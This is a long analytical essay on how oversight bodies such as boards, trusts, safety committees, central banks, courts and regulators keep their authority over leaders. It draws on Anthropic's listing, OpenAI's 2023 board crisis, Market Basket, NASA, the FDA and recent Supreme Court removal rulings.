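When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). It already had $131 billion, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model for a month or two, and trustees could ask for a delay without threatening its survival.

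Anthropic's suppliers might see things differently. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Broadcom, which supplies some of the equipment and offers to finance the payments, bought about $1 billion of the new shares. Google bought about $10 billion and has agreed to provide another $10 billion under certain conditions. In a dispute, the trustees would need to persuade these companies, much as OpenAI's board needed to persuade Microsoft. The companies cannot vote on the trust's directors, but they could hold back money or hardware.

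Employees will also see within minutes, from the share price, how investors react to a decision. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall would erase $150 billion, and someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000. OpenAI's employees had one share sale to protect in 2023, whereas Anthropic's will see the effect of a dispute on every trading day. But staff who have sold most of their shares and diversified their savings will have less to lose from a delay, so much may depend on how soon they can sell.

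Anthropic told investors who bought shares in November that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. By buying anyway, they gave the trust a kind of consent that OpenAI's board never had from the staff and investors who opposed it, though people often accept rules more readily before the rules cost them money.

The listing also makes Anthropic's purpose easier to enforce in court. Delaware lets shareholders sue if they think the directors of a public benefit corporation have failed to balance profit with its other duties. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be $30 billion at Anthropic's value, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. The judges would probably defer to directors who had acted rationally and without a conflict of interest, as in the Market Basket case. But investors who wanted a release and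 investors who feared it could both sue, so the directors would have good reason to record their reasoning. Those records could also show whether they had listened to the trustees.

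## What studies of many boards, regulators and courts show

Sam Altman got his job back five days after OpenAI's board fired him, and in 2014 Arthur T. Demoulas got his back after about two months. People remember such cases because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what overseers should normally expect. Researchers have also studied large numbers of company boards, central banks and courts. Few of these studies were about safety, so their results may not hold for safety bodies.

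### How often boards fire chief executives

*A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) uses news reports and company filings to classify 4,141 CEO departures from listed American companies. It counts 870 dismissals for poor performance and 153 for personal conduct, together about a quarter of the total, or 30% after leaving out interim chiefs, mergers and departures with no known reason.

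The share seems to have risen since. According to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), about 33% of the 2,705 chief executives who left America's 3,000 largest listed companies between 2017 and 2025 were forced out. The share rose from 18.7% in 2017 to about 40% in each of the last three years. The firm sells research on such departures, and its own scoring system treats short notice, short tenure and a weak share price as signs of a forced exit. It could therefore misclassify an executive who left freely in a bad year. Overall turnover was also high. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chiefs in 2025, the most since 2010.

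Exechange's totals imply about 100 forced exits a year among 3,000 companies, so the average company fires its chief executive about once in 30 years. A director who serves for ten years has less than a one in three chance of taking part in a firing. Ilya Sutskever blamed inexperience for the OpenAI board's rushed process, and most boards would be inexperienced too.

Companies often present a firing as a retirement, so any count of firings is uncertain. Gentry and colleagues compared their data with three earlier datasets and found disagreement over what counted as a dismissal in 10% to 25% of cases. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, avoided the problem by not classifying departures. They estimated how often chief executives leave when a company is doing well, and attributed any higher rate in worse times to performance. For example, if 8 in 100 leave in good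 years and 16 in 100 leave in bad ones, poor results explain half of the bad-year departures. By this method, close to half of all departures were due to performance, compared with the 20% that earlier researchers had classed as forced.

Altman and Demoulas don't fit this pattern, because their results were excellent and their boards objected to their conduct. Gentry and colleagues attributed under 4% of departures to conduct. Exechange found 44 such cases in nine years, and where the company gave details, most involved things like relationships with employees or disrespectful behaviour. Boards seem to fire successful chief executives for keeping them uninformed too rarely for anyone to give a useful rate.

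### How often a dismissal fails

Nobody seems to have counted how often boards reverse a dismissal, so the closest substitute is the number of chief executives who return to a job they once held. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* identified 167 of them at S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017, alongside more than 6,000 other chief executives. MacLellan's *Why boomerang CEOs aren’t the worst option, according to new data* (2023) reported 35 at the 3,000 largest companies from 2018 to April 2023.

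Most of these returns were unlike Altman's. The 35 chiefs had been away for an average of two years and four months, and companies often recall a former chief because the successor has failed. Exechange's figures suggest roughly 500 forced exits over the same period. Even if boards had fired all 35 before rehiring them, they would have reversed only about 7% of dismissals, and the share reversed quickly must be far smaller.

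A board still shouldn't conclude that its own decision has a 93% chance of holding. Directors who expect a revolt usually don't try to dismiss the chief, so most dismissals are the safer ones. Dismissing a founder is particularly risky. Founders made up 4% of the chiefs in the MIT Sloan Management Review sample but 44% of those who returned, which implies that around 30% of founders came back, compared with less than 2% of the others.

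Investors' reactions are also hard to predict. Gentry and colleagues' review of earlier research found that markets tended to react positively to dismissals. But *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (2022) found that when CEOs left under heavy pressure, their companies' share prices fell sharply in the days around the announcement. Investors may react better to dismissals they have been demanding than to abrupt ones with no clear reason.

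### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive gradually gets a friendlier board. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) tested whether boards are more lenient when more of their directors joined under the current chief. These "co-opted" directors made up an average of 47% of the board at S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. Their share rose the longer a chief stayed, while the share of formally independent directors remained at about 69%.

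Coles and colleagues then estimated how much a poor share price over the past year raised the chance that a chief would be forced out. The link was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation above average, which on a board of ten is about eight co-opted directors instead of five. The overall share of independent directors made no clear difference, and boards with more co-opted independent directors were also more lenient.

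Companies with co-opted boards may differ from others in ways that also protect the chief executive. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add independent directors, who automatically counted as co-opted. The link between results and dismissal weakened at these companies too, but the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is suggestive.

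A more serious weakness is that Coles and colleagues treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced and every later one as voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen found that departures after 60 were also more common when results were poor, so many were probably disguised dismissals. They found that boards replaced underperforming founders and long-serving chief executives quite readily, and doubted that such executives were as secure as earlier research suggested. This doesn't refute Coles and colleagues, who had separated the effect of co-option from that of tenure, but their two-thirds figure may be too high.

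Later studies mostly found effects in the same direction. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* cites a 2019 study in which co-opted directors made dismissal less likely. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, found that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences, which also protect managers from outside owners. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, perhaps because executives who don't fear for their jobs take more risks.

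That last result matters for safety because a chief executive whom the board won't fire over one bad quarter could use that security to delay a dangerous product, or to release it despite objections.

Directors' loyalty to the person who brought them in probably matters on safety boards too, but the date a director joined is only a rough sign of that loyalty. All three directors who fired Demoulas in 2025 had joined after he became chief executive, but his sisters had chosen them. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board while Altman was running the company, and she voted to dismiss him. Anyone judging a safety committee should therefore ask who picked its members and who can remove them.

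### The social cost of opposing executives

Directors who are independent of the chief executive can still depend on the good opinion of other directors. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives of large American companies about the treatment of directors who backed reforms that gave boards more control, such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. These directors reported that colleagues on their other boards left them out of informal meetings, asked for their opinions less often and ignored their comments. Directors treated this way were less likely to support such reforms again.

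The evidence comes from people's own accounts of how others treated them, and someone who pushes for reform may also be shunned for being abrasive. The corporate world it describes has also changed. Chu and Davis (2016) found that the closely connected "inner circle" of American directors disappeared in the 2000s, when companies stopped favouring people who already had many board seats. In 2000, 61 people sat on five or more major boards, but by 2012 only one did. A director who offends one set of colleagues is now less likely to serve with their friends on another board.

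Shunning is still plausible wherever overseers and the people they check belong to the same small profession. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who opposed Challenger's launch, said colleagues shunned him after he testified about it. AI safety researchers move among a few companies, research groups and government bodies, and may need a reference from someone whose product they once tried to stop. No one appears to have repeated Westphal and Khanna's survey with AI safety researchers.

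### Central banks and their governors

A government that wants to win an election may press its central bank for lower interest rates, which can raise inflation later. Many countries therefore protect the bank's governor by law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared that protection with practice in 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each country's law on features such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and limits on lending to the government, and counted how often the governor changed.

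In rich countries, stronger legal protection for central banks went with lower inflation. In developing countries, the law had no clear link with inflation, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Argentina changed governors almost once a year on average. A fixed term set by law gives little protection if everyone expects the governor to resign whenever a new finance minister arrives.

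A government may sack a central bank governor because prices are rising, so frequent dismissals may not be the cause of the inflation. In *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), Dreher, Sturm and de Haan studied 137 countries and found that inflation, elections and political instability all made a replacement more likely. Sturm and de Haan had found in 2001 that the link between turnover and inflation in developing countries depended heavily on a few countries with very high inflation.

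A governor can also keep the job by giving way. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) uses records of American presidents' contacts with Federal Reserve officials since 1933. It identifies political pressure from Richard Nixon's frequent meetings with the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election, and estimates that such pressure raised prices strongly and for a long time, with little benefit to output. Burns stayed in office, so a count of removals would miss this episode.

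Safety oversight probably has the same gap between law and practice. The charter of the CDC's vaccine committee was still in force in 2025 when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all its members. High turnover among overseers, especially just after disputes, is therefore a better warning sign than a weakly worded charter. But low turnover isn't reassuring by itself, because nobody has a reason to replace the members of a body that never objects.

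### Courts and unpopular rulings

Courts offer the best evidence on diffuse support, Easton's term for accepting a body's decisions even when one dislikes them. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira measured it by asking Americans whether they would accept limits on the Supreme Court's powers, or its abolition, if it kept making unpopular decisions. When they ran such a survey with Lester Spence in early 2001, soon after the Court in effect decided the presidential election for George W. Bush, support was about as high as in their earlier surveys. People's existing view of the Court seemed to shape their opinion of the ruling more than the ruling changed their view of the Court.

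Gibson and Caldeira's explanation was that controversy also reminds people why they respect courts. News about a ruling features robes, a courtroom and legal reasoning, which suggest that judges are different from politicians. But the 2001 survey questioned people only after the ruling, so it could not show whether individuals had changed their minds in opposite directions and the changes had cancelled out.

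Christenson and Glick (2015) questioned the same people before and after the US Supreme Court upheld President Obama's health care law in 2012. Support for the Court rose among people who now saw it as closer to their own politics and fell among those who saw it as further away. It also fell among those who learned that Chief Justice John Roberts had reportedly switched his vote for strategic reasons. Even the Court's support depended partly on whether people liked its decisions and trusted its motives.

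In June 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Gibson (2024) concluded in *Losing Legitimacy* that this ruling, unlike earlier unpopular ones, had seriously damaged the Court's support. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the federal judiciary fell from 67% in 2020 to 54% in 2021 and 47% in September 2022. Most of that fall came before the ruling, though the Court had by then let a strict Texas abortion law take effect.

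The Court's support survived in 2000 but not in 2022, possibly because by 2022 the same people kept losing. Many who disliked the 2000 ruling had also seen the Court decide important cases their way. After President Trump appointed three justices, liberals had less reason to expect such wins.

A safety committee is in an even worse position, because nearly all its unwelcome decisions affect the same managers and staff. Most employees have probably never heard of their company's committee until it stops something. The committee is also newer than the Court, and when Gibson, Caldeira and Vanessa Baird compared high courts in Europe and the United States in 1998, they found that the older ones tended to have broader support.

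People can also escape a company's overseers much more easily than a court. State abortion bans took effect despite the fall in trust in the Court, and Americans who were furious about the ruling still lived under it. OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft within days. A company's safety body might therefore lose its authority almost at once when its support falls, whereas the Court can keep much of its own.

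### When failures are rare

Researchers in all these fields could observe outcomes frequently. Share prices change daily, statistical offices publish inflation every month, and pollsters can repeat a question whenever they like. The most important outcome of safety oversight is the prevention of disasters, which is hard to observe.

If good oversight cut a company's yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, five companies with good oversight would have a 61% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^50), and five with weak oversight would have a 36% chance (0.98^50). Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of oversight a group had. Even with a thousand years of company records for each group, researchers would expect only about ten disasters in one and twenty in the other, and they would still have to rule out other differences between the companies as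 the cause.

Findings about how overseers gain or lose their seats or come under pressure are easier to apply to safety than findings about whether oversight improves results. Researchers can record appointments, dismissals and resignations without waiting for an accident. They could measure results by counting near misses, but a company that reports more of them may simply be more honest.

Safety bodies also struggle to earn support when the failures they guard against are rare. A central bank can point to stable prices, but a committee that delays a dangerous product can usually show only the delay. The FDA got credit for keeping thalidomide off the American market because people could see the birth defects the drug had caused in countries that approved it.

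## Measures for keeping authority, tested against the cases

The eight cases include twelve episodes in which an oversight body confronted a leader or had the power to do so. Four cases have two rows in this table because their two episodes went differently.

| Episode | Formal power | Audience that mattered | Reasons published | Successor or alternative ready | Allies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
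| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff, Microsoft | One sentence | No; two interim chiefs in three days | None outside the board | Reversed in five days |
| Market Basket's board, 2014 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff, suppliers, shoppers | Not clear | Two outside executives | Majority of owners | Owners sold and he returned |
| Market Basket's board, 2025 | Dismiss the chief executive | Staff, shoppers | Same day, without the evidence | Long-serving managers | Majority of owners | Firing held |
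| Google's council, 2019 | Advise | Google's employees | Council never met | No | Few inside Google | Cancelled after nine days |
| Axon's board, 2022 | Advise | Axon's founder, customers | Yes, on resigning | No | Policing Project | Drone paused, board replaced |
| NASA's safety offices, 1986 and 2003 | Advise | Shuttle managers | Staff raised almost no objections | No | None who could stop a flight | Two crews died |
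| NASA's technical authorities, 2024 | Refuse to accept a safety risk | The administrator | Yes | SpaceX capsule | The administrator | Starliner came back empty |
| CFTC, 1998 | Regulate some swaps (disputed) | Congress | Yes, at length | No | No other regulator | Congress barred new rules |
| FDA, 2020 | Authorise vaccines | The public, vaccine makers | Yes, as a numerical standard | Authorisation some weeks later | Vaccine makers, outside advisers | Standard held |
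| CDC's vaccine committee, 2025 | Recommend vaccines | Health secretary, doctors, insurers | No decision in dispute | Pediatricians' own schedule | Medical groups, some states | Members replaced; judge suspended most successors |
| OpenAI's safety committee, since 2024 | Halt releases | Managers, staff | None public | Not public | California's attorney general | Two formal delays, no public fight |
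| Anthropic's trust, since 2023 | Elect and remove most directors | Directors, founders, staff | None public | One of its board seats empty in October 2026 | None known | No public fight |

The overseers clearly got their way in three cases, at Market Basket in 2025, NASA in 2024 and the FDA in 2020. Each time they had an acceptable alternative and influential allies, and they explained why they were acting. Formal power explains the outcomes less well. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but lost within days, while Axon's advisers had no such power and still got the drone project paused. We cannot tell from these twelve episodes which measure made the difference, because the successful overseers used several at once and also had some luck.

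### A written record of concerns

Overseers who write down each request and the leader's answer can later show that a complaint is old and that the leader had time to respond. Market Basket's directors gave Demoulas a list of five items nine months before they suspended him. Hachigian said he put the list in writing to show that the board was serious and expected real action. He later testified that Demoulas, on receiving the suspension letter from him, agreed that he had complied with none of the items. Witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether the directors had raised these points before the list, but Laster found that the directors and the sisters had been asking for more openness for years. He cited a letter in which Glorianne made six modest requests, such as a yearly update for the other owners' children.

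Sutskever's memo at OpenAI was a record too, but nobody had shown it to Altman, and much of it was hearsay. It persuaded the directors, but they could not use it to persuade anyone else.

A board can also reduce the risk of misleading minutes by choosing a secretary who doesn't work for the chief executive. Demoulas's personal lawyer drafted the minutes of the January 2025 meeting. She left out that he had asked each director whether they would fire him, though it was in her notes. She also wrote that the directors saw no negatives in his performance, when they had said nothing. Hachigian then made a misleading edit of his own.

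The main drawback of sharing a record with the leader is that it also forewarns them. When Shea told Demoulas about the list, Demoulas replied that it was time to decide who would run the company. A written warning can also go unheeded, as Roger Boisjoly's did for six months before Challenger's last flight.

### Prompt publication of reasons

People who must choose sides within hours will rely on loyalty or rumour if the overseers tell them nothing. Market Basket's directors gave employees a reason on the day they learned of the suspension, while OpenAI's directors gave their staff one sentence and no example. The comparison suggests that explaining a decision quickly helps, although Market Basket's staff may not have been ready to strike anyway.

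The CFTC published its reasoning at length and still lost, because the people it needed to persuade had already decided. Publishing reasons mostly helps with people who are undecided, and it may give opponents something to attack.

Speed also leads to mistakes. One of Market Basket's directors, Keyes, told the *Boston Herald* that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than not be in charge. At the trial, Keyes admitted that this was secondhand and he did not know who had told him. Laster excused him, but the board could have been seriously damaged if a journalist had found this out in the first week. Overseers can lower the risk by writing their statement before they vote and including only what they know firsthand.

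### A prepared successor

A board can fire an executive more easily when it has a successor ready, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model implies. Market Basket chose leaders its employees already knew. Don Mulligan, its chief financial officer for 27 years, became interim chief executive. Days after the court ruling, the company named Chuck Casassa president. He had started there as a bagger at 14 and had worked for the company for 50 years, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Market Basket names Chuck Casassa president*.

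Before directors remove a chief executive, they need to know whether the successor can do the job, whether the staff would accept the successor, and whether the successor would support the removal. Market Basket's board had two experienced executives in place in 2014, and the staff walked out anyway. Murati was well qualified to run OpenAI, but she did not support the decision to remove Sam Altman.

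Asking a possible successor is risky, because the person may tell the leader. In January 2025 Hachigian sounded out a possible interim chief without discussing it with the full board beforehand, and in the end the directors didn't use him. It is safer for a board to ask every year who would take over in an emergency, and to meet those people. If the chief executive resists, the board learns something useful. Before the March 2025 meeting Hachigian sent Demoulas the names of four executives who could present to the board, and Demoulas brought none of them.

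To stop a project rather than a person, a safety body needs another way to reach the project's goal. NASA could refuse to bring the astronauts home in Starliner because a SpaceX capsule could carry them.

### Standards announced before the decision

If overseers publish a test in advance, people can argue about whether the leader has met it instead of deciding whom they like better. The FDA's two-month rule worked this way in 2020.

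Other published standards failed because the people they restrained could change or waive them. Lawrence Mulloy waived the bar on launching with damaged O-rings six times, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. OpenAI declared a model Critical before it had written the safeguards such a model would need. A standard is much stronger if someone outside the project has to approve any changes and the public can see those changes.

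A fixed rule can also be wrong. The FDA's rule probably led to some deaths in December 2020, and a rule written for familiar dangers may not fit a new one. When nobody can set a sensible number in advance, the two sides can at least agree on who has to prove what, which mattered in both the Challenger and Starliner cases.

### Allies told in advance

The most useful allies can withhold something the leader needs, as the vaccine makers could in 2020. Born had no such ally, and OpenAI's directors gave Microsoft almost no warning.

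Each ally told in advance may leak the news. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that it stays secret is 86% with three allies and 60% with ten (0.95^10).

Overseers can avoid part of the problem by agreeing on principles long before a dispute. The vaccine makers' pledge applied to every vaccine, so the FDA did not have to tell them about a secret decision. A safety committee could similarly ask a company's main investors and suppliers what they would do if the committee halted a release. Their answers might be vague, and they might change their minds when money was at stake, but the committee would learn who to call first.

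Allies also want things in return. A board that consults its largest investor before every difficult decision may end up needing the investor's permission. The FDA's allies were companies whose products it had to judge, which would have been worrying if they had wanted a weaker standard.

### Separate budget and staff

When overseers depend on a leader for information and money, the leader controls what they see. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who checked it, and those staff said little. Schuett and colleagues point out that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, and suggest internal auditors for the role. OpenAI's safety committee has a right to reasonable resources, though apparently no staff of its own.

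Separate funding did not stop NASA's managers from accepting Starliner's faults before its launch. Having information is not enough either. The CFTC had its own staff and received a document showing LTCM's huge debts six months before the rescue, but did not act on it. Staff also need time to read such documents and a clear duty to report what they find.

Money is a small obstacle for the largest AI companies. Employing ten analysts for a year at $1 million each would cost Anthropic about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Distance is a bigger obstacle, because people who work outside a project hear about its problems later than people inside it.

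### Removal protection

Removal protection means a leader can dismiss an overseer only for stated causes or by a stated procedure. It might have kept the 17 vaccine advisers in their posts in 2025. It would have done little for Born, whom nobody dismissed, or for Axon's advisers, whom the company's founder bypassed.

For most of a century, American law on this question rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt cited none of these. Humphrey died a few months later, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

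In 1926, in a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that presidents could dismiss executive officials. In 1935 it ruled that Congress could protect FTC members from removal because the agency's work was more like that of a legislature or a court. Congress gave similar protection to the members of dozens of other agencies.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 she lost by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned as follows:

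1. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone.
2. Officials use that power when they write binding rules for private parties, judge them in an agency's own proceedings or sue them for the government. The FTC does all three.
3. The president answers to voters for how officials use the power, so he must be able to dismiss them at will.

The majority called *Humphrey's Executor* "a result in search of a rationale" and overruled what remained of it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be the exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

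That exception came the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the governors' protection because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the early national banks. It also held that a president must tell a governor the charges and let her answer them before removing her, though perhaps only in writing. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

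| Overseer | Can a rule limit dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Members of federal agencies that regulate private parties | Probably not, after *Slaughter* |
| Governors of the Federal Reserve | Yes, with stated cause, notice and a chance to answer |
| Judges of the Tax Court and similar courts | The Supreme Court left this open |
| Federal civil servants | Yes for now, but the government disputes it |
| Federal bodies that only investigate and report | Possibly, since they may not use executive power |
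| Company boards, trusts and committees | Yes, within state law, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers |

The Supreme Court has since shown little interest in narrowing the ruling. The day after *Slaughter*, it refused to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). In October it also declined to hear the case of a former member of the National Labor Relations Board (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*).

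Civil servants matter too, because they include the FDA's vaccine reviewers and NASA's safety engineers. The administration has dismissed some federal employees by citing the president's constitutional powers instead of following civil service law. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled against this practice, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). George Chuzi, who represents dismissed employees, argues that this ruling and another like it matter to career staff who received similar dismissal letters (Chuzi, 2026, *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*). Other courts may disagree, and an appeals court was due to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges that autumn (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*).

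Whether an overseer stays in office during a lawsuit may matter more than who wins it. Lower courts ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court blocked the order, so she would have missed most of the FTC's decisions for over a year even if she had won. Cook stayed in office throughout her lawsuit. A rule that keeps overseers in office until a judge has ruled could help more than a longer list of permitted causes for removal.

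Congress can still limit a president's control in other ways, such as by requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority for decisions. Suppose an agency has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. If the president dismissed those two, the remaining three could not act.

This helps only if people need the agency's approval. If companies may proceed unless the agency objects, a president who wants less regulation can dismiss members until the agency can no longer object. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules could make agencies slow or unable to act. Alternatively, Congress can set up independent bodies to help with its own work, which Roberts expressly allowed. Such a body could investigate a danger and publish its findings, but could not order anyone to stop.

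### Confirmation by a court

A court can settle who holds an office. The Market Basket directors' victory may have discouraged further resistance, since Demoulas chose not to appeal.

But the ruling came more than seven months after the firing, and the stores had been open all that time. The judge confirmed authority that the directors already had in practice. OpenAI's board lost its authority within five days, before any court could have held a trial. The lawsuit over the vaccine committee shows another limit, because the medical groups won but were left with no working committee.

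Directors who go to court also open their own conduct to scrutiny. In the Market Basket case, the two sides introduced testimony from eleven witnesses and nearly 500 exhibits, including private messages between the directors and the sisters. A court may protect a regulator less than it protects directors, because Congress can change the law that the judge applies, as it did after Born's dispute.

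### Where the measures conflict

Secrecy is the most awkward requirement because it conflicts with warning allies, approaching a successor and hearing the leader's side. Delaware law leaves directors some room. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *No Advance Notice Required*, reads the Market Basket opinion as letting directors consult each other, shareholders and advisers outside meetings, provided they then report what matters to the full board and allow a real discussion.

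Paid suspension partly resolves the conflict between surprise and fairness. Market Basket's directors acted without warning, and their lawyers then interviewed Demoulas before the board made its final decision. OpenAI's board could have tried the same with Altman and hired an outside investigator that Friday. But during a suspension, nobody knows who will end up in charge. Demoulas used his suspension to run a publicity campaign, and staff at a fast-moving company might leave before an investigation ended.

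Publishing reasons can conflict with protecting witnesses. An overseer can publish the complaints that do not depend on witnesses and show the rest to someone both sides trust, such as a retired judge. That person would say publicly whether the evidence supports the decision. This process would have taken OpenAI's board at least a few days. It would work better if a board chose the judge before needing one.

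Most of these conflicts are sharpest in the last few weeks before a confrontation. Overseers can openly hire staff, write standards, meet possible successors and agree on rules for dismissal. A leader may resist these steps, but an overseer who proposes them in a quiet year isn't accusing anyone.

### When the overseer is wrong

Measures that protect good oversight bodies would also protect some bad ones. A body can misjudge the evidence, pursue its members' own interests, or become captured, meaning that it serves the people it is supposed to check or another group with an interest in its decisions. If nobody can correct it, it may keep making the same mistake for years.

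| Measure | Would it protect a bad overseer? |
|---|---|
| Written record | Less, if the leader can see it and reply |
| Published reasons | Less, because outsiders can check them |
| Prepared successor | Just as much |
| Standards set in advance | Less, if they are public and open to challenge |
| Allies told in advance | Just as much, and perhaps more if the industry has captured it |
| Separate budget and staff | Just as much |
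| Removal protection | Just as much |
| Confirmation by a court | Yes, unless it broke the law or acted in bad faith |

The vaccine committee shows that protecting members from removal can also entrench poor appointments. A rule against dismissing members would have kept the 17 experts in their seats in 2025. But if Kennedy had filled the committee as vacancies arose, the same rule would have stopped the next health secretary from dismissing his appointees, even unqualified ones. People who want such a rule should consider whether they would still want it if their opponents had chosen the members.

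The strongest case against protecting overseers is Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* that if a protected agency fails, voters cannot tell whom to blame or remove someone who deserves it. He added that agencies freed from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, and the CFTC's defeat in 1998 partly supports this claim. But the case against protection is weaker when the overseer's job is to check the person who can dismiss it, and in companies, where no electorate can punish a reckless chief executive. In those cases, it may be better to give the power of removal to someone other than the leader. At OpenAI, for example, the foundation could need the attorney general's consent to remove a safety committee member mid-term.

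Review corrects some mistakes but also overturns some good decisions. Suppose overseers stop twenty projects, preventing fourteen harms and blocking six good projects. If an appeal panel reverses four of the six mistakes but also two of the fourteen good decisions, the overseers prevent twelve harms and block two good projects. That is a good trade if the harms are product recalls but a terrible one if each is a lost shuttle, so for dangers that severe the reviewer should overrule only on strong evidence.

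Fixed terms limit how long a bad appointment lasts, and work best if members' terms end at different times. If the vaccine committee's 17 members served four years each and about four left every year, a new president's appointees would become a majority early in the third year. No administration could then fill 13 seats in its last year, which was Kennedy's fairest complaint, or all 17 in its first. Fixed terms do less to correct a body that chooses its own members, as Anthropic's trustees do.

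The other two safeguards depend on a duty to give reasons, because a reviewer needs reasons to review and whoever appoints the next member needs to know how the last one performed. The duty is also less of a burden for a good overseer than for a bad one. NASA's procedure for dissent is a useful model. Reasons can still become a formality if nobody reads them, or if lawyers write them to reveal as little as possible.

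Overseers could also be allowed to stop an activity immediately while an independent reviewer decides within, say, 30 days whether to uphold the stop. A mistaken stop would then usually delay a company by a month. The rule would need to state what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. For a rocket launch, the stop should probably stand, because a mistaken delay mostly costs money. For a vaccine during an epidemic, the choice is harder, because people can die from the delay as well as from an unsafe vaccine.
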